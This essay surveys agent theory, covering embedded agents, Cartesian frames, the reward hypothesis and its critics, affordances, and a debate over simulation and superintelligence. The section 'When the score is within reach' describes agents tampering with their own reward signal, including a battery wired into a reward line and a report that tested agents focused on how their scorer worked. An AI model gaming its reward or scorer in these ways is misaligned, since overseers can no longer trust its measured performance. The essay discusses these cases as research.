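In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called a related idea the big world hypothesis. They argued that the world is much bigger than any agent, so an agent may be too small to hold the best fixed policy and should keep adjusting a rough one.

Suppose a lamp is off for 100 minutes, then on for 100 minutes, and so on forever. An agent can store only one number, its forecast for the next minute, where 0 means off and 1 means on. The best fixed forecast is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every minute. If the agent instead always forecasts what it just saw, it is wrong only once every 100 minutes, so its average squared error is 0.01. The small agent therefore does better by continually updating its forecast, even though the lamp's rule never changes. A larger agent with room for a counter could learn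 the pattern once and stop learning.

Researchers usually study this by putting an artificial limit on an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) wanted the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, they model the agent as a finite part of an environment that can carry out any computation. Conway's Game of Life is one such environment, and an agent there would be a patch of cells. A ten-by-ten patch has $2^{100}$ possible states, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, while the grid around it is infinite. However large the patch is, it can't produce every pattern of behaviour.

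They also prove that if the outside affects the patch only through its inputs, the rest of the grid is a partially observed game for the patch. This supports the representation reading because it recovers a player and a board from a world that had no such division, although someone still has to choose the patch.

To measure how well an agent keeps adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity as how much shorter a program that produces the agent's future behaviour can be if the program has access to the agent's past. An agent that blinks on and off forever has almost no interactivity, because its future is easy to describe even without its past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also has almost none, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. High interactivity requires complicated behaviour that the past does help to predict.

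Nobody can calculate this exactly, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate it by comparing the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. They then prove that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from how the score is defined, because an agent that has stopped learning is identical to its frozen copy and scores zero. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as running a restaurant, must keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as a speculative thesis.

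Their experiment is more informative. It used an agent that observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that it couldn't yet predict but could learn to. Deep networks made only of linear layers managed this, and did much better with more layers. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear element, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. The task was small and artificial, but most successful game-playing networks are nonlinear, so a similar weakness on larger tasks would be a problem for the method reading.

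KataGo's repeated losses to the ring trick show what can go wrong when learning stops. But AdA adapted to new tasks without changing its network. So a player in a big world has to keep changing something, though this could be its memory rather than its network.

### When the score is within reach

An embedded agent may be able to affect its own score, because the score is a physical thing, such as a voltage in a wire, a number in a computer's memory or a mark that a person writes down. Samuel's program had no such option, since no move in checkers can change how the program counts pieces.

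Suppose the reward in the three-cell corridor reaches the agent through a wire in the middle cell, and the agent has a battery. If it walks right, it gets a reward of 1 and the game ends. If it stays in the middle and holds the battery to the wire, it gets a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

An agent that only maximizes its total should therefore use the battery and never visit the last cell. MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) discusses a 2011 paper in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some advanced agents would take control of their own inputs in this way. The interview compares them to laboratory rats that could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. An agent whose goal was knowledge was an exception, because it learns nothing about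 the world from a faked input.

These results are about ideal agents that calculate what will bring the most reward. A program that learns by trial and error tends to repeat whatever earned rewards during training, so it may never use the battery unless it has come across the trick or can work it out. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

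A designer can try to avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about the world rather than about the signal. An agent whose goal is to be in the last cell has no reason to use a battery that keeps it in the middle. But the designer has to define "being in the last cell" in terms of the agent's model of the world, and that model may change as the agent learns.

### One move, made by the programmer

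Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, tried to write an equation for an agent with no special status in its world. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can then alter or destroy them. Then they made the environment do the agent's computing as well, just as the grid in the Game of Life works out what every pattern does next. The value of a history is

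$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \,\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is its content at all earlier steps. The environment assigns a probability $\rho$ to each possible next content. The function $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$.

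AIXI's equation has a "max" for every future action, but this equation has none, because the environment determines everything the agent does after it starts. The only choice is which program to start with, and the best agent is the program within a given length limit that leads to the highest value.

In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a square of cells in the Game of Life. It scores 1 for every step in which a pattern called its "heart" survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting arrangement of cells is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent might have to detect and dodge gliders, and it may drift away from its original cells, so the boundary between agent and environment can blur or disappear.

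This gives an embedded agent a definite score and a definite best program. It also avoids the puzzles about self-knowledge, because it ranks programs by how well they do, regardless of how they reason. The drawback is that the game now has only one move, which the programmer makes. Orseau and Ring accept this and add that the programmers are part of the environment too. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at the world from outside, which nobody inside it can do.

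AIXI can also no longer be said to do well everywhere. An environment that can read an agent's code can single out that agent. For every agent, there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent full reward, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment.

### A table for each way of drawing the line

Garrabrant's own proposal keeps the boundary between agent and environment but lets people move it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a rule that gives one possible world for each pair of act and state. A frame is a table like Milnor's, except that its entries can be worlds instead of payoffs.

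In Garrabrant's 2020 slides, also called *Cartesian Frames*, one example has weather that is either rain or sun and an agent that either carries an umbrella or doesn't. The first two rows of this table show the agent's two choices. The last two are for an agent that can also let its choice depend on the weather.

| Act | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
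| Don't carry one | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it's sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant says that an agent can observe the rain if, for any two of its acts, it has an act that matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. An agent with all four rows of the table can observe the rain, but an agent with only the first two can't, because it has no way to carry an umbrella in the rain and leave it at home in the sun. We can therefore work out what an agent observes from the table, without having to specify an input channel at the start.

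Frames also let people compare different descriptions of the same situation. A company can be the agent in one frame, and its sales department the agent in another. An agent that makes a binding promise becomes a smaller agent with fewer rows. Garrabrant and colleagues relate this to Savage's worry that the best act in a small world might not be the best in a larger one. In their example, a driver chooses between a seaside road, worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and a highway that is always worth 5. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the highway is better. When she discovers a country road that is always worth 6, her table gains a row, and the mathematics of frames describes exactly how the old table fits into the new one.

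This restores the table of moves and outcomes, including the outcomes of moves that the agent never makes. The 10-dollar row is still there even if the agent always takes the 5. But somebody has to fill in that row and supply the possible worlds. The theory also starts from free choice, so it doesn't explain how a physical object comes to have choices. It can describe a robot's jammed wheel as part of the player or as part of the board, but it doesn't determine which description is right.

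Engineers choose such a line whenever they connect a language model to software that turns its text into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this separation makes parts easier to replace and the system easier to oversee, but can also create bottlenecks and make the system sensitive. A more integrated agent may be more capable but harder to supervise.

### An agent that predicts itself

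Another repair is to let the agent be uncertain about its own behaviour. AIXI predicts how the environment will respond to each action, but not which action AIXI itself will take. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied a version that treats its actions and observations as one sequence to predict, and proved that several suspected failures of AIXI as an embedded agent do occur. One difficulty is that AIXI's list of programs can't include a world that contains AIXI.

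In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, replace AIXI's list of environments with a list of universes, each describing the agent and its surroundings together. As an alternative to reflective oracles, they construct a predictor that can assess universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The true universe can then be on the list, and each agent's predictions of the others and of itself become accurate as play continues.

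Predicting oneself changes what counts as a good move. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks there is a probability $s$ that the other will choose as it does, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3s \qquad \text{defect: } s + 5(1 - s) = 5 - 4s$$

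Cooperation is better when $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In standard game theory, each player instead takes the other's choice as fixed. A player then gets 1 or 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1.

An agent that starts with a preference for simple universes tends to expect some similarity between players. Two different programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one take about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent's beliefs always connect its own policy to its environment to some degree. They also define new kinds of equilibrium in which players take this connection into account.

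Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to choose this way, picking the action that would be the best news even when it doesn't cause the good result. Critics say that a person who reasons like this might avoid the doctor because people who visit doctors are more often ill. Defenders reply that someone who already knows their own symptoms learns nothing more about their health from deciding to go. This reply works well for the doctor example, but the dispute remains for two copies of a program, because there the agent doesn't yet know its own decision.

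With this approach, a player that is part of the world can again have accurate beliefs and reach an equilibrium. But the universal version needs a prior over every computable universe, so nobody could run it, and it doesn't explain what an agent with limited computing resources should do. The guarantee of accurate prediction also covers only what actually happens, not the results of actions the agent never takes. An agent could correctly predict that it will always take the 5 and still be wrong about what would happen if it took the 10.

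## 2021 to 2024: whether every goal is a score and every move can be listed

The agents in these theories, embedded or not, start with a score that somebody has already written. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Reward is enough* that the choice of score may matter little. They argued that an agent that maximises almost any simple reward in a complicated enough world will need perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence.

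### One reward and many abilities

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. The squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, hold them on a slippery branch, bury them and remember where they are. If its neighbours steal, it also gains by misleading them about its hiding places. Memory and deception need no separate reward, because a squirrel without them eats less. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might learn to follow conversation, since what people say about dinner helps it predict the mess.

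Silver and colleagues think a single reward can also produce better versions of these abilities than separate training would. A program trained only to label pictures is penalized equally for every mistake of the same kind. But mistaking a crocodile for a log matters much more to a swimmer than to someone walking past, so an agent rewarded for surviving would look more carefully before getting into the water.

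They treat social skill the same way, counting other agents as part of the environment. In matching pennies, a player who notices that the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time can do better than tossing a coin by always showing the side that beats heads, which wins 60 per cent of the rounds.

A program can learn a lot of language by predicting text, but speech also has effects. A salesperson learns which sentences lead to sales, and people dealing with a new disease may need to say things nobody has written down.

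Legg and Hutter measured general intelligence across many environments, but Silver and colleagues think one is enough if it is sufficiently rich. For example, a fruit-eating animal finds a different tree every day, and may also have to cope with an injury or a drought. Even a reward of 1 for every round pebble an agent collects might be enough, because collecting as many as possible could require it to understand tides, invent tools and set up a company.

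The paper combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that intelligent behaviour can be understood as serving a reward. This is close to the representation reading but stronger. Anyone can invent a reward afterwards to fit a behaviour, for example by rewarding the squirrel for burying nuts. Silver and colleagues claim that abilities follow from rewards that aren't defined in terms of those abilities.

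The other claim is the method reading, applied to something like the natural world instead of Go, and it is that powerful agents that learn by trial and error would, in practice, acquire these abilities. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture, and they give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They also accept that a newborn gazelle can't learn to run from lions by trial and error. It needs some knowledge from the start, which evolution supplies for animals and designers supply for machines.

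### Whether anything could count against it

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at goals by reward, so saying that maximising reward produces intelligence only repeats the definition. He compared the argument to that of the student in Molière's play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

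The argument isn't completely circular, because researchers can test for perception or language without mentioning reward. They could put learning programs in a simulated forest, reward them only for finding food, and see whether they begin to talk. Small experiments have had some success. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a mostly critical paper, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that reward-maximising agents have developed their own codes with some of the structure of language.

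But a failure in the forest wouldn't refute the hypothesis. A defender could say the forest was too simple or the learner too weak, since Silver and colleagues allow for agents that use algorithms nobody has discovered yet. So the charge that the hypothesis can't be tested is fair against its general form, but not against a version that specifies the learner, the world, the reward and the amount of practice.

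Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. AlphaZero didn't have to discover that players take turns, or that it couldn't throw the board on the floor, because its designers let it choose only legal moves.

Selection can still produce something new when the available actions are small and can be combined. AlphaZero's designers gave it the legal moves but not the openings that it built from them. Roitblat is right about the mouse, though, because an animal without wings can't learn to fly, whatever the reward.

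### Learning from experience

Language models soon made the paper look out of date, since they gained many of these abilities mainly by predicting human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) replied that such models were approaching the limits of what they could learn from human data, and predicted that the next agents would learn mostly from their own experience. Silver and colleagues had given a reason for this in 2021, when they argued that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

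One of the essay's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language, then generated about 100 million more by practising with software that checks every step. The checker turns proving a theorem into a game with exact rules and a clear win.

Everyday goals have no such checker, so Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements from the world. An agent that helps someone get fit might receive a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback could adjust how much each one counts. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh sleep against steps.

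VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* describes the essay as conceptual and forward-looking, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a language model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a tidy format, with no human examples of reasoning at this stage. The model began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. This supports the idea that a simple reward can produce habits that aren't rewarded directly. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so its starting point was very different from a squirrel's.

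*DeepMind built an AI that invents* reports Silver's statement that a system used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, which outperformed those designed by people. That partly answers Roitblat, because people no longer have to design the learning algorithm. But the published tests were mostly on video games, and people still chose the games.

Silver repeated his view of language models in a WIRED interview in April 2026. *The Shape of the Ask*, which reports the interview, raises other minds as a difficulty. A Go program can practise as much as needed because a copy of itself is a good opponent, but a copy of a medical program is a poor substitute for a frightened patient. If the medical program practises on simulated patients, it learns how the simulator responds, and the simulator's makers probably had to learn from people how patients respond.

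### One number or several

Vamplew and colleagues mainly criticize the idea that a reward can be a single number. Animals have to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, and a driverless car has to balance speed, energy and safety. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of aims. Vamplew and colleagues answer that for some good compromises, no choice of weights gives them the highest score.

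Suppose a taxi can drive in three styles, with scores out of 10 for speed and comfort. Driving fast scores 10 and 0, driving gently scores 0 and 10, and driving moderately scores 4 and 4. If speed has a weight of $w$ and comfort a weight of $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{fast: } 10w \qquad \text{gentle: } 10(1-w) \qquad \text{moderate: } 4$$

With any choice of weights, either the fast or the gentle style gets at least 5, so the moderate one never ranks first. But a passenger who wants neither score to be terrible would choose the moderate style.

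A single number can still capture this passenger's goal. The taxi could receive the lower of its two scores at the end of the trip, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This requires keeping track of both scores until then. So the example counts against adding up weighted rewards minute by minute, but it doesn't show that the final score needs two numbers.

Some goals can't be reduced to one number. Suppose a driver always puts safety first and cares about speed only when comparing equally safe trips. The driver prefers a fast safe trip to a slow safe one, and a slow safe trip to a crash. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's third axiom then requires some gamble between the fast trip and a crash to be exactly as good as the slow trip. No gamble meets this requirement, because the driver prefers the slow trip if there is any chance of a crash, even one in a trillion, and the fast trip if there is none. Few people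 have this preference, since anyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a tiny risk of dying to eat there.

Engineers often settle for a weight that gets the most important comparisons right. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training agents that search for information before they answer a question. The reward is the answer's score, between 0 and 1, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in the search. A perfect answer always beats a worthless one, but an answer worth 0.5 with full progress gets 0.75 and beats an answer worth 0.6 with no progress. The researchers chose the weight by testing several on saved runs to see how often each weight reversed the original ranking.

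The practical case for keeping several rewards is stronger than the mathematical one. A taxi that learns about speed and comfort separately can change its driving as soon as a passenger is in a hurry, while one that has seen only a combined score may have to learn again. Separate rewards also help an agent recognise a conflict that nobody prepared it for. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can recognise the new conflict, stop and ask a person, if there is time.

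The evidence from biology is less decisive. No known signal in the brain serves as a universal reward, and animals value food more when they are hungry. But a single reward can also vary with hunger if the state includes how hungry the animal is. So the biology is a reason to doubt that brains learn from one number, but it doesn't rule out describing an animal's choices with one.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that the pebble collector resembles the thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. This is a reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't count against the claim that the agent would be intelligent. Giving the agent several rewards might make it safer, but only if the designers remember to include what matters.

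### Two gardens and two colours

Some clear goals cannot be expressed as rewards for individual actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for rewards that depend only on the present situation, the action and its result. Its simplest interesting example has two situations and two actions.

Suppose a robot plants one flower a day, alternating between the front garden and the back. Each flower is red or white, and the robot's choice doesn't affect which garden comes next. The owner wants one colour in the front and the other in the back, but doesn't mind which goes where. Four policies give each garden a fixed colour, and two of them are acceptable.

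Let $f_R$ and $f_W$ be the rewards for planting red and white in the front garden, and $b_R$ and $b_W$ the rewards at the back. Then

$$(f_R + b_W) + (f_W + b_R) = (f_R + b_R) + (f_W + b_W)$$

The left side adds up the totals of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up the totals of the other two. The same four rewards appear on both sides, so the sides are equal whatever the rewards are. If both acceptable policies earned more than both of the others, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. Discounting doesn't change this, since it multiplies the front rewards by one number and the back rewards by another, and the robot can't change either number because it can't change the schedule.

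The table shows the totals over two days for one failed attempt, and for a reward that also depends on the previous day.

| Front | Back | Acceptable | 1 for red in front, 1 for white at the back | 1 at the back if the colour differs from the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | White | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| White | Red | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Red | Red | No | 1 | 0 |
| White | White | No | 1 | 0 |

The first reward ranks one of the acceptable policies last. The second ranks every policy correctly because it uses a small piece of history. We could also describe this as adding yesterday's colour to the state, as Shannon did when he made whether the king had moved part of a chess position.

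The same problem arises if someone wants a robot to cross a grid in a straight line, in any direction. If always going north is a best policy, and so is always going south, east or west, then every direction is a best move in every square, so a robot that zigzags also does as well as possible. The problem goes away if the state includes the robot's last direction.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists for a task in a small, fully known world. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies, usually in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed widely. Random sets of policies don't look much like human goals, so we can't infer from these results how often designers will run into the problem.

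Another of their results, which matters more for a learner in a large world, is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two worlds but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which world the agent will enter may be unable to write its reward. This is less of a problem if the designer can say what should happen rather than which policies are acceptable, because one ranking of possible histories can apply in any world.

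### Which goals become rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from such a ranking. They wanted to know when Sutton's reward hypothesis is true. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to gambles over whole histories. If a person's preferences satisfy them, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for a new step $t$ can simply be the change in utility that it brings:

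$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h)$$

In the garden, suppose a finished pair of flowers of different colours has a utility of 1 and everything else has 0. A white flower at the back then gets a reward of 1 after a red one in front, and 0 after a white one. The rewards always add up to the utility of the whole history, so four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened.

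The drawback is that the reward can require a lot of memory. After 30 days, the robot could have planted any of more than a billion sequences of colours, and in the worst case the reward would have to distinguish all of them. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that a limited agent and a limited observer might both be unable to calculate the reward.

They proved that a reward can depend on the latest step alone exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Suppose the same first step comes before two possible futures. It may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. The utilities then obey

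$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

A first step can therefore make the choice between two futures less important, but it can't change which future is better. The garden breaks this rule because white is better at the back if the first step put red in front, and red is better if it put white there.

Risk aversion can also violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a player receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. The player's score is the average total minus three times the variance, which measures how much the total varies. Always adding 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Adding 1 only after receiving 0 always makes the total 1, for a score of 1. The better policy depends on the first result, so the state has to include it.

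Other goals fail one of the first four axioms, and adding memory doesn't fix this. Suppose a courier company wants to make as much profit as it can while keeping its average emissions at or below a cap. An ordinary van makes a profit of 1 and emits exactly the cap. A fast van makes 3 but emits one unit too much, and a bicycle makes 0 and emits one unit less than the cap. The company prefers the ordinary van to the fast one. But if a coin toss decides between a van and the bicycle, the company prefers the fast van, because average emissions are then exactly at the cap and average profit is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary van. Mixing each van with the bicycle in the same way has reversed the preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

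The reversal happens because the cap applies to an average over possible outcomes. If it applied to what the company actually emitted during the year, the company could rank each year's record directly, and a coin toss would no longer reverse its preference. Describing the goal more carefully may remove some apparent exceptions to the reward hypothesis.

People who can't compare two values, such as justice and mercy, violate the first axiom. A designer can force a choice between them, but the resulting reward reflects the designer's judgment, and the mathematics provides no way to tell whether that judgment is good.

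So a person with consistent preferences over histories can have a reward that matches them, which supports the representation reading. This result doesn't settle Hutton's question of what should count as winning, and it is less helpful to someone building a learner, because they need a reward that a machine can calculate. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a finite list of observations and actions. Some biologists and complexity researchers deny that organisms have anything like a complete list of possible actions.

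### The uses of an engine block

The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordances" for the actions that an object makes possible for a particular creature. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, illustrate this with a coffee mug, whose uses depend partly on the user's body. A person can drink from it, a rodent can hide behind it, and an insect can land on it.

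Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, argued that affordances can't form a set in the mathematical sense, so nobody can deduce from a theory of sets how living things will evolve. In 2022, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman applied this idea to artificial intelligence in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object beforehand. An engine block can power a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut, and there is no point at which the list is complete.
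2. One use doesn't imply another. Knowing that the block holds down papers doesn't allow anyone to deduce that it cracks coconuts.
3. An algorithm can search only the possibilities that its definition already contains.
4. Organisms do find new uses, so what they do is more than running an algorithm.

This goes further than Savage's worry about large worlds, because Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think that no complete list exists to be searched.

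The second premise is true but proves little, because learners don't rely only on deduction. Someone who has handled stones can guess that a heavy object with hard corners will hold down papers and break a shell. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* takes this view of robots, holding that insight into a new use must be computable from remembered links between actions and perceptions. It gives the example of a macaque using a rock as a hammer. This is a working assumption in robotics rather than a proof, but it shows what an algorithmic explanation could look like.

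### Listing movements instead of uses

A more direct reply is that a robot doesn't need a list of uses if it has a list of movements. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, and ten times a second each joint can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still. That gives $3^7$, or 2,187, possible commands at each step, and about $10^{334}$ sequences in ten seconds. If the arm can crack a coconut with an engine block in that time, one of those sequences does it, even if nobody has thought of using the block that way.

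We may still be able to describe what the robot does in endless ways. When it leans the block against a door, we could say it is propping the door open or letting in air. But these are the same movement, and the robot only has to search through movements. So the third premise is true of the robot's commands, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

The reply leaves a problem, because no robot could try all $10^{334}$ sequences. A list of every possible string of letters would contain every future novel, but it wouldn't help anyone write one. The robot has to learn which few movements are worth trying, so the argument that uses can't be listed becomes a question about how well machines can generalise.

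An accident can also change what the same movements achieve. *Emergence of Organisms* imagines a floor-sweeping robot that bumps into something and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit the bumps on the floor near its charging sockets, so the robot can now reach the sockets sooner. Nobody had listed this use of a dent, but the robot's wheels still take the same commands, and a learner rewarded for staying charged could discover that driving over the bumps now helps. That reply would need more work for a robot that attached a new arm to itself, because its list of commands would grow. Roitblat's mouse is similar because it would need a different body to fly.

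Learning programs have found uses for objects and actions that their designers didn't plan. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide and seek in a simulated room with boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and their reward depended only on whether the hiders were seen. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Later, some seekers discovered how to ride across the room on top of a box, which surprised the researchers.

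The simulator's rules already allowed box riding, but no person had listed it, and an ordinary algorithm found it using a short list of actions. The experiment is weaker evidence about efficiency, because training took hundreds of millions of rounds.

Language models can suggest new uses for objects without testing them. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked people and chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat them. Some of the chatbots' ideas may have come from their training text, and naming a use is easier than carrying it out. But the results make it hard to argue that an algorithm needs a complete list of uses before it can propose one.

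In 2024, Jaeger and several colleagues moved the argument from uses to goals in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They hold that an organism can set its own goals because it builds and maintains itself. They argue that its goals, its actions and the opportunities it notices keep changing one another, and that no algorithm can completely capture this process.

Listing motor commands doesn't answer this version, because a sequence of movements doesn't determine which results are worth pursuing. The robot arm can find a way to crack the coconut only if it has some basis for preferring a cracked coconut to a whole one. Silver and colleagues would answer that a broad reward can produce narrower goals. A robot rewarded for staying charged might come to seek out sockets, then maps, then people who know where the sockets are, and drop each goal when it stops helping. Its designers would still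 have chosen the reward, whereas an organism's needs come from keeping itself alive. But a squirrel doesn't choose to be hungry either, so the difference between its goals and the robot's may be smaller than the 2024 argument requires.

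## From 2023: whether the physical world can be simulated and then played

The hide-and-seek agents could play hundreds of millions of rounds because their room was simulated. A real robot would wear out long before it finished that much practice. So the method reading depends partly on whether a learner can practise in a simulator and then act well in the physical world. Isaac King and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, in late 2023.

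### King's case

In November 2023, Lee published an article explaining why he wasn't afraid of superintelligent AI. He thought chess had misled people. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the game is simple and predictable, and most real problems aren't. King replied in a long comment on Understanding AI that this was a category error. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The world follows fairly simple, deterministic rules, the laws of physics, so each "move" has a known outcome that a program can search.
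2. The world's tree of possible moves is vastly larger than that of chess. But the chess tree is already far too large to search completely, and programs manage by ignoring most of it and relying on rough judgments, such as counting a rook as 5.
3. People supplied those judgments for Deep Blue, but AlphaZero learned its own through self-play. AlphaStar also learned by trial and error, in a game where players have to reason about what they can't see.
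4. War and diplomacy are therefore the same kind of thing as board games, only more complicated.

King also thought a network could learn from physical data, such as the Large Hadron Collider's output, which he put at more than a petabyte a day. He expected an AI that could predict physics to predict human behaviour as well, since people are physical. Another reader objected that nobody can predict how proteins interact to build a single cell, let alone what a person will do. It was evidently King who replied, in a follow-up comment, that he meant a network that learns to predict the results of many kinds of experiment, much as AlphaZero learns to judge a position without searching everything that could follow. He thought a program that calculates the laws step by step would be hopeless even for one molecule.

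King wrote that AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 25 games to 3, but AlphaZero lost no games in the match that Silver and colleagues reported in 2017. It won 25 games with White and 3 with Black, so King probably mistook its wins with Black for Stockfish's wins. He was right that training took about nine hours, and *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) gives the same time for 44 million games. But 5,000 specialised processors generated those games, and one of them alone would have needed about five years.

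A more serious flaw in King's comparison of sizes is that it greatly overestimates how many choices a player has and greatly underestimates how many situations it might face. He compared the 35 or so legal moves in a chess position with the $10^{80}$ particles in the observable universe, but particles are more like pieces than moves. The robot arm with seven joints had 2,187 possible commands at each step, however many atoms were in the room. The number of states is far larger than $10^{80}$. Even if each particle could be in only two conditions, there would be $2^{10^{80}}$ states, a number with about $3 \times 10^{79}$ digits.

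The first of these errors weakens his own case, because a short list of moves is easier to search. The hard part is predicting what each move leads to. A chess program can find the next position with almost no computation, but for a robot pushing a cup, working out the next state is most of the problem, even before chaos and quantum chance limit what anyone could calculate.

Collider data probably wouldn't help much with people either. Colliding protons obey the same laws as a person negotiating a contract, but the particles are arranged so differently that a network could predict the collisions perfectly without learning anything about contracts.

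### Lee's reply

Lee answered in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He accepted that simulation works for some simple physical tasks, and that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect if the skills still carry over. But he gave three reasons for thinking that accurate simulation gets much harder as tasks get more complex.

The first is other people. To simulate a police officer directing traffic, a programmer has to simulate the officer's brain as well as the body. Running a company or negotiating a contract also depends largely on predicting what people will do.

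Another problem is missing information about the starting conditions. Lee imagined China's leader, Xi Jinping, asking an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, what weapons its allies have kept secret and how American voters would react. It couldn't deduce any of this from first principles, and China couldn't stage practice invasions to collect the data.

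Lee's last reason is that a simulator will probably leave out failures that engineers haven't thought of. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out, and they need to know how rockets fail to decide this well. For example, fuel might slosh around in a tank and push the rocket off course. Engineers who know enough to simulate this can usually just design the rocket to avoid it.

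He concluded that realistic simulation requires real data, so simulation can't replace collecting it. Chess is the same game on a screen as on a board, but driving a simulated car well is a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one.

In a closing comment on Understanding AI, a reader, evidently King, agreed that even a superintelligence would need external data for its simulations. He said the two of them didn't disagree all that strongly, and differed mainly over how much better a superintelligence's simulations could be than human ones. That is a large concession, because his first comment had treated the outcome of each move as known.

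### Buildings that stand up the first time

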